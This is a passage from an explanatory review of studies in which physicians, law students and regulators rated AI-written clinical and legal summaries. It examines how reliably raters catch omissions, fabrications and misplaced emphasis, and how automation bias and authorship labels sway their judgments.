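In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (November 2026), Dua, Wolff and colleagues directly tested how much the choice of question matters. They had Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model, and Med42-v2-70B, a medical model, each summarize the notes from 200 hospital admissions. A judge then compared the two summaries of each admission several times, with a different question each time.

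The judge was a language model, not a physician, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. It shows how the ranking of two summaries can reverse when the question changes, but it does not measure how often physicians would reverse their choices.

In this study, an omission is a fact that appears in the physician's discharge summary but not in the model's, and an addition is a fact that appears only in the model's. The table gives the number of admissions in which the judge favored each model.

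| Question | Llama | Med42 | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer omissions of facts found in the notes | 48 | 98 | 54 |
| Fewer additions that the notes support | 159 | 21 | 20 |
| Fewer additions that the notes do not support | 135 | 61 | 4 |
| Better overall clinical quality | 77 | 86 | 37 |

The judge picked a winner on both of the first two questions in 135 admissions, and in 102 of these (76%) it preferred a different model on each question. This is largely because Med42's summaries contained about 14% more facts than Llama's, so they tended to leave out less and add more. Additions that the notes support aren't errors, so the second question mainly measures whether a model is as selective as the physician.

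Physicians also favored Llama on the third question, which is closer to asking about fabrications. A separate count of facts showed the same pattern. Med42 omitted fewer of the facts that both the physician's summary and the notes contained (3,601 compared with 4,210), but it made more unsupported additions (3,705 compared with 2,657). A developer would choose Med42 if omissions mattered most and Llama if fabrications did. The result for overall quality was close to even, so that question alone would not have shown this difference.

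The fact counts also came from a language model. Five clinicians checked a sample of its decisions about whether the notes supported a fact, and agreed with 19 of 20.

In the same counts, only 18.8% of the facts in the physicians' discharge summaries had support in the notes the models received, which is a problem for comparing models to physicians. For some long stays, the models could not fit all the notes, but the share was even lower, at 14.3%, in the 114 admissions where everything fit. The unsupported facts may have come from conversations with the patient, test results or medication orders that were not in the notes, or decisions made on the day of discharge.

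A rater who has only the notes may see such a fact as a sign that the physician's summary is complete or, as may have happened at UCSF, count it as a fabrication. This could affect the Stanford results too. The researchers there counted a statement as invented if it could not be inferred from the source text, but a radiologist writing an impression has also seen the scan. Some of the statements counted in the experts' 12% may therefore have been true.

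Asking separate questions doesn't guarantee separate judgments either. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, experts compared GPT-4o with a small model trained on medical data. They preferred the small model by 47% to 25% on factuality, 48% to 25% on clinical relevance and 42% to 25% on conciseness. The small model may have been better in all three respects, or the experts may have formed one general impression and repeated it, much as the crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues marked factual errors in answers that were merely off-topic. The Stanford physicians did answer the questions differently on radiology reports, where they favored the model in their study for completeness but had no average preference for conciseness.

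### What headache specialists valued

Even careful scores for completeness and correctness may leave out much of what experts care about. For *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists each wrote a 200- to 300-word summary of the research on one clinical question, such as how to treat cluster headaches. Three AI systems answered the same questions in early 2025. Each specialist then judged all four summaries for each of five questions that other specialists had answered.

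Each summary started with 10 points on each of three measures: correctness, completeness and conciseness. It lost a point for each flaw the specialist found. The best AI system, which used Anthropic's Sonnet, scored 9.12 on correctness to the experts' 9.14, 8.40 on completeness to their 8.86, and 9.52 on conciseness, the same as the experts. None of these differences was statistically significant. Yet when the specialists picked their favorite of the four summaries, they chose the expert's in 26 of 50 cases, nearly twice as often as Sonnet's.

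Some physicians may have favored the expert's summary because they could tell an expert had written it. When asked which of the four summaries was the expert's, physicians were right 64% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. But one specialist who correctly identified the expert's summary thought GPT-4o's might be more useful because it gave dosing ranges.

The specialists' comments suggest other reasons for the gap. The specialists valued summaries that interpreted the research instead of listing findings, cited major trials and guidelines, and followed the order in which a clinician considers treatments. They also valued judgment on controversial points, such as a warning that it was too early to draw a conclusion. The three headings don't clearly cover any of these qualities, but an overall preference can reflect them.

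Several comments described misplaced emphasis. One specialist called a summary "oddly surgery-heavy", and another complained that a summary gave rare details and "focused too much on diagnosis". Such a summary can still score well on both completeness and correctness. A conciseness rating reflects this fault only if the overemphasized material is also unimportant. Researchers who want to measure misplaced emphasis need a question about it, such as what a reader would conclude from the summary alone.

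These were summaries of published research for clinicians, not of patients' records, and there were only ten questions. Specialists reading a discharge note might value different things. The scoring also deducted one point for each flaw, however serious, so a wrong dose counted the same as a repeated sentence.

### Errors that the answers cannot reveal

Asking physicians separately about completeness and correctness solves one problem with asking for an overall choice. If a physician says that summary A is more complete but summary B contains less false information, a developer can see both judgments and decide how much weight to give each. If the physician notices that a drug warning is missing, good prose should no longer outweigh the omission.

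But the questions cannot reveal errors that physicians don't notice, and an answer can be wrong when some errors are easier to notice than others. Suppose summary A of Mrs. K.'s note contains two distortions, calling the spot on her lung "a scar" and blaming lisinopril for her kidney trouble. Summary B contains one fabrication, an appointment that nobody made. A physician notices each distortion 20% of the time and the fabrication 90% of the time, independently, and answers the correctness question by comparing the number of errors noticed. That physician would say that A contains less false information 58% of the time, even though A has twice as many errors. The physician would choose B 7% of the time and call the two equal 35% of the time.

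Ties are just as hard to interpret. "Equal" on correctness can mean that neither summary has an error, that both have the same number of errors, or that the physician found none of the errors. The 45% of judgments in the Stanford study that rated the summaries equivalent could include all three cases.

None of these studies established the true number of errors, so none can give a detection rate. Some could have come closer to one with little extra work. Five physicians judged each Stanford pair, so if each had marked the errors they saw, the researchers could have used the overlap to estimate how many errors everyone had missed. The doctors in the primary care study invented the patient records themselves, so each could have listed the facts a colleague would need before anyone wrote a summary. The researchers could then have checked how often the raters noticed that a summary had left one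 out.

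## How many errors physicians miss when reviewing AI drafts

For *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care physicians review 18 AI-written replies to patients' messages. The researchers had planted errors in four of the replies, so they knew how many errors the drafts contained. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the errors were still there.

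### Four planted errors in replies to patients

One draft misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not flag urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

For each error, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with it adequately, according to a summary of the study by epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that only five caught the child's ketoacidosis. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four, according to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*.

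Between seven and nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four edited the draft but left the error in. Editing a draft therefore doesn't prove that the physician found the error.

After reviewing the drafts, 95% of the physicians called them helpful, 90% trusted the AI's performance and 75% (15 physicians) considered the drafts safe to use. Only one physician had caught every error, so at least 14 of those 15 had sent a patient a draft that still contained an error.

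With 20 physicians, these rates are imprecise. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the share of physicians in general who would miss it could plausibly be from about 43% to 82%. Four errors are also too few to show which kinds of errors physicians miss most.

A physician might notice an error and leave it uncorrected, such as a misspelled drug name that the patient would still understand. Some may not have known the current vaccination advice, in which case reading more closely would not have helped. But a physician who recognized ketoacidosis in a child would be very unlikely to send advice about a stomach bug, so those who sent it probably missed the error.

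The physicians reviewed replies to patients one at a time, so the experiment measured experts' attention to AI-written text and is only indirect evidence of how they compare summaries. A second summary might have drawn attention to a missing fact, while a long hospital record would have made checking harder. If physicians comparing summaries noticed a missing warning a third of the time, and 70% of those who missed it preferred the flawed summary's prose, the simple model described earlier predicts that the complete summary would win 53% of choices. If 90% preferred the flawed summary's prose, the complete summary would win only 40%.

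### Whether automation bias explains the misses

Physicians may miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output. Medical Economics lists three other explanations: seeing one's own view confirmed in the draft, fixing on a plausible diagnosis, and fatigue. Any of those three could explain the ketoacidosis case. Stomach bugs commonly make children vomit, so a tired physician might have accepted that diagnosis from a human colleague too.

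Biro and colleagues suspect that the good drafts made the physicians less careful. Fourteen of the 18 drafts had no planted error, and people tend to check a system less closely the more reliable it seems. If they are right, users of a tool that makes fewer errors could be less likely to catch the ones that remain. But every physician worked from AI drafts, so the experiment cannot show how many would have made the same mistakes in replies they wrote themselves.

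Human review has worked much better on notes produced by speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), cites research in which it reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But those errors may be easier to notice, because speech recognition often produces a wrong word that makes no sense in its sentence, while an AI-written reply about stomach bugs reads well even if it contains an error.

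### Lighter editing at NYU Langone

Automation bias should lead physicians to leave more errors in AI drafts than in equally flawed drafts by people. The NYU Langone pilot described earlier comes close to testing this, because its residents edited both AI and human drafts. Small and colleagues selected 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days, and did not tell the ten residents which summaries were AI-written.

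The researchers measured editing as the minimum number of single-character changes needed to turn the draft into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer version. The table gives averages per summary.

| Measure | AI drafts | Physicians' drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Words before editing | 282 | 226 |
| Words after editing | 237 | 207 |
| Share of text edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
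| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |

Small and colleagues conclude that the AI drafts were closer to the hospital's quality standard and needed less work. The text residents added partly supports this. They added far more to the physicians' drafts, probably because those drafts had more gaps. Hospitalists who later compared the edited versions still found the AI-based ones more complete.

The physicians' versions did better on fabrications, but in 43 of the 52 comparisons they won, the hospitalists called them only "slightly" better. In discussions afterwards, the hospitalists attributed many of the AI's inaccuracies to awkward language and events in the wrong order. The 2023 models behind the tool could not take in a whole record, so the tool gave them summaries of summaries, a workaround that often muddled the chronology and that newer models no longer need.

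Small and colleagues call the result the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. The result is weaker evidence that residents were less vigilant with AI drafts, because nobody counted the errors before editing. Suppose the AI drafts started with four errors each and the physicians' drafts with two. If residents removed half the errors in each draft, the AI drafts would still have twice as many, even though residents had checked both equally well.

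The smaller share of edited text also doesn't show how many errors physicians missed. Restoring "probably" to "The spot is a scar" in a summary of Mrs. K.'s note takes nine characters, including a space, while cutting a repetitive paragraph takes hundreds. Yet the first change could greatly improve the summary, while a resident who made only the second could leave every error in place.

The residents did not know who had written each draft, so any bias probably came from the text itself rather than an AI label, unless they recognized the AI's style. In *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review), William Small, the study's lead author, said that AI can persuade clinicians that what they are reading is correct. NYU Langone has since linked every fact in the AI's summaries to the note it came from. The links make statements quicker to check, but facts that the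 summary leaves out have no links. The hospital also planned a randomized trial in which only some clinicians would have the tool.

Subramanian and Rosner warn that clinicians who use such a tool for years might start to write as it does and repeat its errors and biases. The pilot could not have detected this, since each resident spent only minutes on a draft.

### What physicians reported about three tools

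Physicians who try out AI tools on their own patients' records often report the errors they find. These reports show which kinds of error physicians notice, but they don't give a detection rate. In three California pilot tests, physicians were asked for such reports.

At the University of California, San Diego, ten physicians tested a tool that summarizes patients' charts before the hospital put it into use. They rated 208 summaries and commented on 147. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) sorted the comments by topic and found 46 remarks about missing information and five about hallucinations or other false information. One physician pointed out that a summary left out a patient's ongoing assessment for a kidney transplant, which one of the summarized notes mentioned. Another noticed that a summary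 described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as moderate when the cardiologist had called it severe. Kahl and colleagues count this error as a hallucination, but it is a distortion in the sense used here.

The physicians also rated each summary positive or negative. Some criticized summaries they had rated positive, which means they had noticed a fault but discounted it.

At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a visit and drafts the clinic note. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked them to assess drafts for errors and rate how much harm each error could do if uncorrected. The physicians assessed 356 of the 7,545 notes the tool drafted in two months.

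In the third pilot, 11 Stanford hospitalists received a new AI-written summary of each patient's hospital stay every night, which they could use, edit or ignore. The tool, MedAgentBrief, ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much newer model than those in the studies above, and checked its own drafts for hallucinations. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the physicians used its text for 57% of 384 discharges and gave detailed feedback on 100 summaries.

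| Pilot | Texts | Omissions | Hallucinations | Other errors of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, chart summaries | 147 with comments | 46 remarks | 5 remarks, including other false information | 20 remarks about confusing content |
| Davis, clinic notes | 356 | 18% of notes | 11.5% of notes | 9.3% with misattributed or wrongly included information |
| Stanford, hospital summaries | 100 | 25% of summaries | 2% of summaries | 20% with inaccuracies |

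Omissions were the most common error in all three pilots, but the margin depends on how errors are categorized. At Stanford, omissions were 12 times as common as hallucinations, but another 20% of the summaries contained inaccuracies. Up to 22% therefore contained something false or unsupported, almost as many as had an omission. At Davis, up to 21% of the notes contained a hallucination or misplaced information, slightly more than the 18% with an omission. Only the San Diego physicians complained far more about missing information than about false statements. Their tool could handle just 8,192 tokens, and 27 remarks concerned this and other technical limits.

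Some of the errors that the Stanford study counted as omissions were of other kinds. According to the study, which TechTarget quotes, omitted content typically fell into three groups: plans for stable chronic conditions, uncertainty about the diagnosis that the summary did not fully convey, and details that the summary mentioned but that deserved more attention. The second group would count here as distortions, like calling Mrs. K.'s spot a scar, and the third as misplaced emphasis. Physicians can evidently notice misplaced emphasis in summaries of their own patients' stays, even when a form has no category for it.

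Most reported errors were minor. The Stanford physicians saw no potential for harm in 88% of the unedited summaries and rated one as likely to cause moderate harm. That summary described a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but omitted that the patient had already completed a nine-day course and was taking the oral ones to prevent an unrelated infection (Stanford, 2026). Two independent investigators later decided that the summary posed no risk.

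At Davis, 19 of the 356 notes (5.3%) contained an error that a physician thought could do serious harm. One note listed diabetes for a patient who did not have it. Another left out a patient's weight loss, fatigue and change of medication.

Physicians at Davis left 15% of the 960 drafts with vendor data unedited. They reported no problems in 68% of the notes they assessed, so leaving a draft unedited does not necessarily mean they were careless. The amount of editing varied widely, with one physician changing an average of 1.9% of the words and another changing 69.3%. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking how many notes physicians leave unedited, because a rise could be an early sign that they are becoming less vigilant.

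### Why reports undercount errors

Physicians can report only the errors they notice. Suppose a share t of notes contains an omission. If physicians report it in a share d of those notes, and wrongly report one in a share f of the other notes, then:

share of notes with a reported omission = t × d + (1 − t) × f

If there are no false alarms, f is zero and the reported share of notes with an error cannot exceed the true share. If the Davis physicians noticed omissions in a third of the notes that had them, the reported 18% would correspond to a true share of 54%. If they noticed hallucinations in half the notes that had them, the reported 11.5% would correspond to 23%. The gap between the two kinds of error would then be 31 percentage points instead of the reported 6.5.

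Reported rates are therefore lower bounds on the true rates among the notes assessed, as long as false alarms are rare, which may not be the case for omissions. The Davis form asked whether the draft left out anything the physician would have written, which could include matters of taste. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that some of the items missing at Stanford concerned events after the overnight draft, or test results stored outside the notes. These do not count as omissions in the sense used here, because they were not in the summarizer's source, though the reader still lacks the information.

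The assessed notes may also be unrepresentative. Most Davis physicians assessed fewer than the 20 notes requested, and all were volunteers. If physicians are more likely to give feedback when something is wrong, the reported rate could be higher than the rate across all notes.

### Why omissions are easier to miss

An omission leaves nothing in the text to prompt a physician's memory, and O'Kane and colleagues agree that omissions may be especially hard to spot. Memory also fades with time, and physicians at Davis typically assessed a note about four hours after the visit, with a quarter of assessments coming at least 21 hours after it. They took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form, so few can have checked the note against a recording.

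The Stanford study relied on physicians' feedback to find omissions, so its data would not include any that the physicians could not identify. This limits the reassurance in its statement that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review".

There is little direct evidence on whether physicians miss omissions more often than fabrications. Kahl and colleagues state that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations, but they did not measure this. The best test would be to plant omissions and fabrications of similar importance in the same summaries and count how many of each type the physicians report. No published study appears to have done this. The experiment by Biro and colleagues had too few errors for such a comparison.

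Indirect evidence comes from comparing physicians' reports with more thorough checks. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, a physician graded notes from several AI scribes while listening to the recordings and consulting the transcripts. Omissions made up 84% of the errors, compared with 45% of the problems reported at Davis, where physicians relied mainly on memory.

The contrast is similar for serious errors. Doctors who checked notes against transcripts for Asgari and colleagues found 3.4 major omissions for every major hallucination. The Davis physicians reported seven omissions and nine hallucinations that could do serious harm. At the transcript study's ratio, nine serious hallucinations would have come with about 31 serious omissions.

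Physicians' failure to notice omissions would explain this, but so might other differences between the studies. The Davis scribe may have left out less. The studies also defined serious errors differently. Asgari and colleagues counted each missing transcript sentence separately, so one omitted topic could count as several omissions.

The San Diego comments do not fit the pattern. Physicians there reported nine times as many omissions as false statements, even though they did not check the summaries systematically. The tool's small capacity probably caused many of the omissions. The physicians also chose which notes to summarize, and in some comments they compared the summary with a particular note. They may have found more omissions because they had the source in front of them and used it.

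## Law students ranking summaries of Supreme Court opinions

A bad summary can lead a lawyer to cite a case for something the court never decided. There is less research on which errors legal raters notice. The most detailed evidence comes from *CaseSumm* (Heddaya, MacMillan et al., 2025), in which law students ranked five summaries of the same US Supreme Court opinion and separately reported false statements.

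### Five summaries of one opinion

The Supreme Court publishes an opinion explaining each decision, along with an official summary called a syllabus. A lawyer employed by the Court writes the syllabus, and the Justices approve it. Heddaya and colleagues collected about 25,600 opinions with their syllabuses, from 1815 to 2019. They kept only the majority opinion from each case, so a summary could ignore a dissent without omitting anything from its source.

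The students compared the syllabus with four other summaries. One came from Westlaw, a commercial legal research service, and another from Oyez, a free website about the Court. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote the third, with instructions to use language suited to an educated general audience. The fourth came from Mistral 7B, a small open model that the researchers had trained on 5,455 opinions to imitate the Court's syllabuses.

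The students were in their second or third year of law school, so they had some professional training but less than the physicians in the medical studies. They read an opinion and then ranked its summaries from 1 (best) to 5 on four qualities: whether a summary included everything needed to understand the facts, judgment and reasoning, left out irrelevant information, was clear, and read like the work of a well-trained lawyer. They completed 57 readings of 33 cases.

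The law students had little time to check the summaries. The researchers expected each case to take 45 minutes and paid $15 per case. Opinions in the larger test set averaged 6,640 words, and the five summaries together added about 2,000. At 240 words a minute, a common reading speed for adults, reading everything once would take 36 minutes, leaving nine to assign 20 ranks and look for errors. Paying per case also rewards speed, an incentive OpenAI had avoided by paying its labelers by the hour.

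### Ten comparisons in each ranking

Each ranking of five summaries contains ten pairwise comparisons, so the 57 readings produced 570 comparisons on each quality. These contain less information than 570 separate choices, because a student who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. Students also could not declare ties, so some choices between near-equals may be arbitrary.

A summary's average rank shows what share of its comparisons it won:

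share won = (5 − average rank) / 4

A summary with an average rank of 3 won half of its comparisons. Heddaya and colleagues calculate that their study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.52 rank points, which equals 13 percentage points in the share of comparisons won. A summary would therefore have to win about 63% of its comparisons for the study to reliably distinguish it from one ranked in the middle.

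Their figure applies to testing whether one summary's average rank differs from the middle rank of 3. Showing that one summary outranks another is harder, because both averages are uncertain and a high rank for one leaves fewer high ranks for the other. If students ranked at random, the difference between two summaries' ranks would have a variance of 5, compared with 2 for a single rank. The smallest detectable difference would then be about 0.83 points. Repeated readings of the same case could raise that threshold, while strong agreement among students would lower it.

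### GPT-4 above the official summary

The students most often preferred GPT-4's summaries. The paper charts the average ranks without listing the numbers, so the table below describes them in words. The lengths are averages for the larger test set.

| Summary | Words | Students' rankings | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 321 | Usually highest, especially on clarity | Similar to the syllabuses |
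| Mistral 7B, trained on syllabuses | 447 | Above average, level with the syllabuses | 10, the most of any |
| Official syllabus | 750 | Level with or below the two AI models | Fewer than Mistral |
| Oyez | 332 | Often below GPT-4 | Similar to the syllabuses |
| Westlaw | 142 | Below average on relevant information, clarity and style | Fewer than Mistral |

GPT-4's summaries were less than half as long as the syllabuses, yet the students ranked them at least as high for including relevant information. GPT-4 may have selected the information better, or the students may have judged completeness by how well they understood the case after reading a summary, which would favor one written for a general audience. Nobody listed the facts that each summary should contain, so the rankings can't show which explanation is right.

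Some evidence suggests that the students considered content. The amount of wording each summary shared with the syllabus had a correlation of 0.54 to 0.57 with the students' rankings for relevant information, but almost none with their rankings for clarity. So the students did not simply form one general impression and repeat it. However, the overlap partly reflects length, and students may have assumed that Westlaw's very short summaries left things out.

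GPT-4's advantage did not extend to factual correctness, on which it was about level with the syllabuses and Oyez in the detailed results. The paper's introduction might suggest that GPT-4's summaries contained more errors, because it describes them as often surpassing human-written ones "except in factual accuracy".

Preference data can leave out errors even when raters report them. The students ranked summaries on four qualities, none of which was accuracy, and reported false statements on the same form. Mistral's summaries had the most reported errors but matched the official syllabuses on all four qualities. A reward model trained on these rankings would learn that the two were about equally good.

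### The errors students reported

The students found at least one error in roughly 20% of Mistral's summaries. According to the main text, they counted false facts, but according to the appendix, they answered a yes-or-no question. If the appendix is right, the ten reported errors would be ten flagged summaries out of 57 readings, or 18%, which fits the published figure.

This rate is low compared with what more thorough checks have found. The UCSF hospitalists reported more than one false statement per narrative written by GPT-4 Turbo, a much more capable model than Mistral 7B. Most of the story summaries that Subbiah and colleagues collected contained an error, although the stories were far shorter than court opinions. The students therefore probably missed many of Mistral's errors.

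Heddaya and colleagues compared each flagged summary with the opinion and found serious distortions. Mistral's summary of a case about law school admissions described the rejected applicant as Black, although the opinion implied that he was white. Its summary of a death penalty case said that a trial court had ruled for the prisoner and found Texas's system unconstitutional, when the court had rejected all his arguments. Mistral's summaries also garbled the name and citation of a precedent and misstated when the police had held a suspect without outside contact.

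GPT-4's errors were subtler. In a case about flag misuse, it wrote that the Court had rejected the state's interest in preserving the flag as a national symbol. The Court had instead assumed, for the sake of argument, that this interest was valid, and still found the law unconstitutional as applied to the defendant. A lawyer who trusted the summary would get the outcome right but misstate the reasoning, which is often what matters when citing a precedent.

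The other GPT-4 example is debatable. The summary said that a federal accounting board oversees audits of public companies, which is true, but the opinion describes much wider powers, including over accounting firms' hiring and professional development. As the terms are used here, this is closer to an omission than a false statement.

The researchers checked only summaries that students had flagged, so they could confirm some of the errors students caught but could not count the ones students missed. They also did not establish whether the student who flagged a summary had noticed the same error they did. Some cases had several readers, but those readers reported too few errors for the overlap between their reports to give a useful estimate of the total number of errors.

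GPT-4's apparent parity with the syllabuses is uncertain because subtle errors are easier to miss. Suppose students noticed half of Mistral's errors but only a tenth of GPT-4's. Ten reported errors for Mistral and two for GPT-4 would then each correspond to 20 real errors.

### Accuracy scores for Indian and British judgments

In *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models* (Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh, 2024), law students also scored summaries of much longer texts. Three senior students at an Indian law school each rated summaries of 25 UK Supreme Court judgments and 25 Indian Supreme Court judgments, without knowing which summarizer had produced them. The UK judgments in the test set averaged about 14,500 words, and the Indian ones about 4,800.

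The students scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including informativeness (how much essential content it captured) and factuality (whether its statements were accurate). The table gives the average scores for the UK judgments on three of the four qualities.

| Summarizer | Informativeness | Factuality | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, given long passages | 3.01 | 4.06 | 3.67 |
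| Legal-Pegasus, trained on UK judgments | 3.53 | 3.90 | 3.44 |
| Davinci, an older OpenAI model | 3.67 | 3.73 | 3.22 |
| ChatGPT, given short passages | 3.34 | 3.68 | 3.26 |
| CaseSummarizer, which copies sentences | 3.09 | 3.62 | 3.13 |

CaseSummarizer only copies sentences from the judgment, so it cannot invent any, yet the students gave it the lowest factuality score. They also ranked it last on a third set of texts, US government reports, but third of five on the Indian judgments. The low scores may have been justified, since Deroy and colleagues cite research showing that copied sentences can mislead out of context, for example when "he" no longer refers to the right person.

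But the students may also have found it hard to separate accuracy from coherence. Across the five summarizers, average factuality and coherence scores had a correlation of 0.98 for the UK judgments and 0.95 for the Indian ones. Informativeness did not follow the same pattern. The correlations alone don't show that students confused accuracy with coherence, because a summarizer that takes longer passages as input may produce text that is better in both respects. Correlations between a few averages can also be much higher than those between individual scores. The students agreed with each other least about factuality (0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed more about coherence (0.56), although it should depend more on taste.

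The researchers read summaries themselves and found errors that a rater would need to catch. Davinci's summary of one UK judgment said an agency was trying to recover £4.5 million from a woman. The judgment mentioned $2.5 million, and the model seemed to have taken "4.5" from a clause number in a settlement. Another summary described two women as Moroccan and Tunisian when both were from Morocco. The study does not report whether the students saw these summaries, so it gives no detection rate.

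The scores also show a conflict between coverage and faithfulness. ChatGPT with long passages had the highest factuality score and the lowest informativeness score in both countries. In a separate test on Indian judgments, Deroy and colleagues told ChatGPT to avoid hallucinations. Automatic measures of consistency improved, but the average summary contained 13.9 names of people, organizations and similar items, down from 16.5. If raters notice fabrications more easily than missing names, they will favor such summaries even when the reader needed the names.

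### A lawyer's summary in last place

In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, Hemrajani (2025) asked 50 advanced law students to rate summaries of a dispute over insects in a hotel's fruit juice. Five AI models and a practicing lawyer with one year of experience had each summarized the complaint and the hotel's reply in one page. The students did not know that a human had written one of the summaries.

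The lawyer's summary scored slightly lower than every model's, and Anthropic's Claude 3 did best. In their comments, students said the lawyer's summary was too brief and left out essential evidence and legal provisions. They also noticed fabrications. One pointed out that Meta's Llama 2 had invented evidence that the customer had complained on the hotel's website.

Llama 2's summary still outscored the lawyer's. Some students may have missed the invented evidence, while others may have noticed it and minded the lawyer's omissions more. Hemrajani also suggests that the detailed AI summaries raised students' expectations. All the summaries covered a single dispute, so the result may reflect one lawyer's choice to be brief.

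The students did penalize fabrications heavily when they rated lists of relevant past cases. They rated the lawyer's list highest, and a manual check found that every case the models listed was either invented or inapplicable. A student can find out that a case doesn't exist by searching for its name, but catching an invented detail about a customer's complaint requires carefully comparing the summary with the case file.

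### When the label changes the verdict

Legal raters may also judge a text by who they think wrote it. Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, tested this with 33 lawyers and 42 law students in the Czech Republic. The participants scored two one-page documents in which a debtor acknowledges a debt, both written by people, but one labeled "AI-generated" and the other "human-crafted". The researchers swapped the labels for half of the participants.

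The label changed how correct people thought the same document was. The longer document averaged 4.87 out of 5 when labeled human-written and 4.44 when labeled AI-written. The shorter one averaged 4.50 and 4.00. Thirty-five participants rated the document labeled human-written as more correct, seven rated the one labeled AI-written as more correct, and 33 gave both the same score.

Lawyers favored the document labeled "human" by 14 to 5 and students by 21 to 2, a difference between the groups that could be due to chance. Both documents met the legal requirements, yet both groups tended to see one as more correct, and experience did not clearly prevent this. The experiment used no summaries or planted errors, and Harasta and colleagues did not test whether the label helps readers find real mistakes.

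Blinded raters may also start with a mistaken belief about who wrote the summaries. The Supreme Court study did not identify who wrote each summary, but an email told the students that they would evaluate summaries from "our AI-based tool". If they believed this, any prejudice against AI would also have applied to the official syllabuses. Students who recognized the format of a syllabus, which places the Court's conclusions after the word "Held", may have treated it differently.

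### A regulator's blinded trial

Professional staff preferred human summaries by a wide margin in a trial at the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services. Amazon Web Services ran the trial in early 2024, using Llama 2 to summarize public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. According to a news report quoted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, ten ASIC employees wrote the human summaries.

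Five other employees assessed the summaries without knowing that AI had written some of them. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) reports that they gave the human summaries 61 of 75 possible points and the AI summaries 35. Three of the five later said they had suspected they were in an AI trial, so the blinding was imperfect.

*The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good*, from interest.co.nz, quotes the assessors' comments at length. The comments cover all the kinds of error at issue. One summary contained analysis that did not come from the submission. Another left out much of a passage about ASIC, and the assessor could name the page. A third opened with a minor recommendation on government procurement, which the assessor recognized as misplaced emphasis.

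The task probably made omissions easier to find, because its scoring criteria included whether summaries identified references to ASIC, references to regulation, and recommendations. An assessor could look for these in the source and check whether they appeared in the summary, which is more concrete than judging whether a summary is complete.

Even so, people disagreed about what the AI had got wrong. ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, told a Senate committee that the AI's work "wasn't misleading, but it was bland". According to Amazon's draft report, some summaries did contain misleading information. Longo may have seen fewer summaries than the assessors, or he may have remembered that they were dull more clearly than he remembered their errors.

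The large gap in scores is weak evidence about current models, because Llama 2 is several generations old and the team spent only one week improving its prompts. The assessors were also specialists in regulatory policy, and the source documents were policy submissions instead of court decisions.

### How the legal evidence compares with the medical

The legal evidence is much thinner than the medical evidence. The UCSF hospitalists listed about 470 errors, including omissions. In the Supreme Court study, students reported only ten errors for the worst summarizer, and nobody counted omissions. In all three studies of legal case summaries, the raters were also students rather than practicing lawyers.

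Experienced legal examiners can miss errors on a first reading. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers had AI models write judgments for the exam that qualifies people to sit on Poland's National Board of Appeal. The texts cited statutes that did not exist and applied real ones to irrelevant points, but the exam jury at first thought the judgments seemed legally valid. Closer examination revealed the faults, but someone making a quick comparison might have relied on the first impression. These were complete judgments, not summaries, so the case does not show how often a lawyer would miss an error in a summary.

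None of these legal studies planted errors in summaries or listed all the errors already there, so none can give a detection rate. The Supreme Court's syllabuses would work well for measuring one. An experimenter could change "assumed" to "rejected" in one copy and delete a key holding from another, then ask lawyers to choose between summaries and report any errors. With 57 independent readings of one altered copy, a detection rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

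## Summaries of court decisions that shift the emphasis

Misplaced emphasis is probably the hardest kind of error to catch. If a court considers a defendant's best argument at length and then firmly rejects it, a summary that spends four sentences on the argument and half a sentence on the rejection will make the case look close. Every sentence in the summary may be true, so a rater has to know how much each point mattered in the whole judgment, which usually means reading all of it. Few studies include a question about emphasis, and the form for the law students who ranked summaries of Supreme Court opinions had none.

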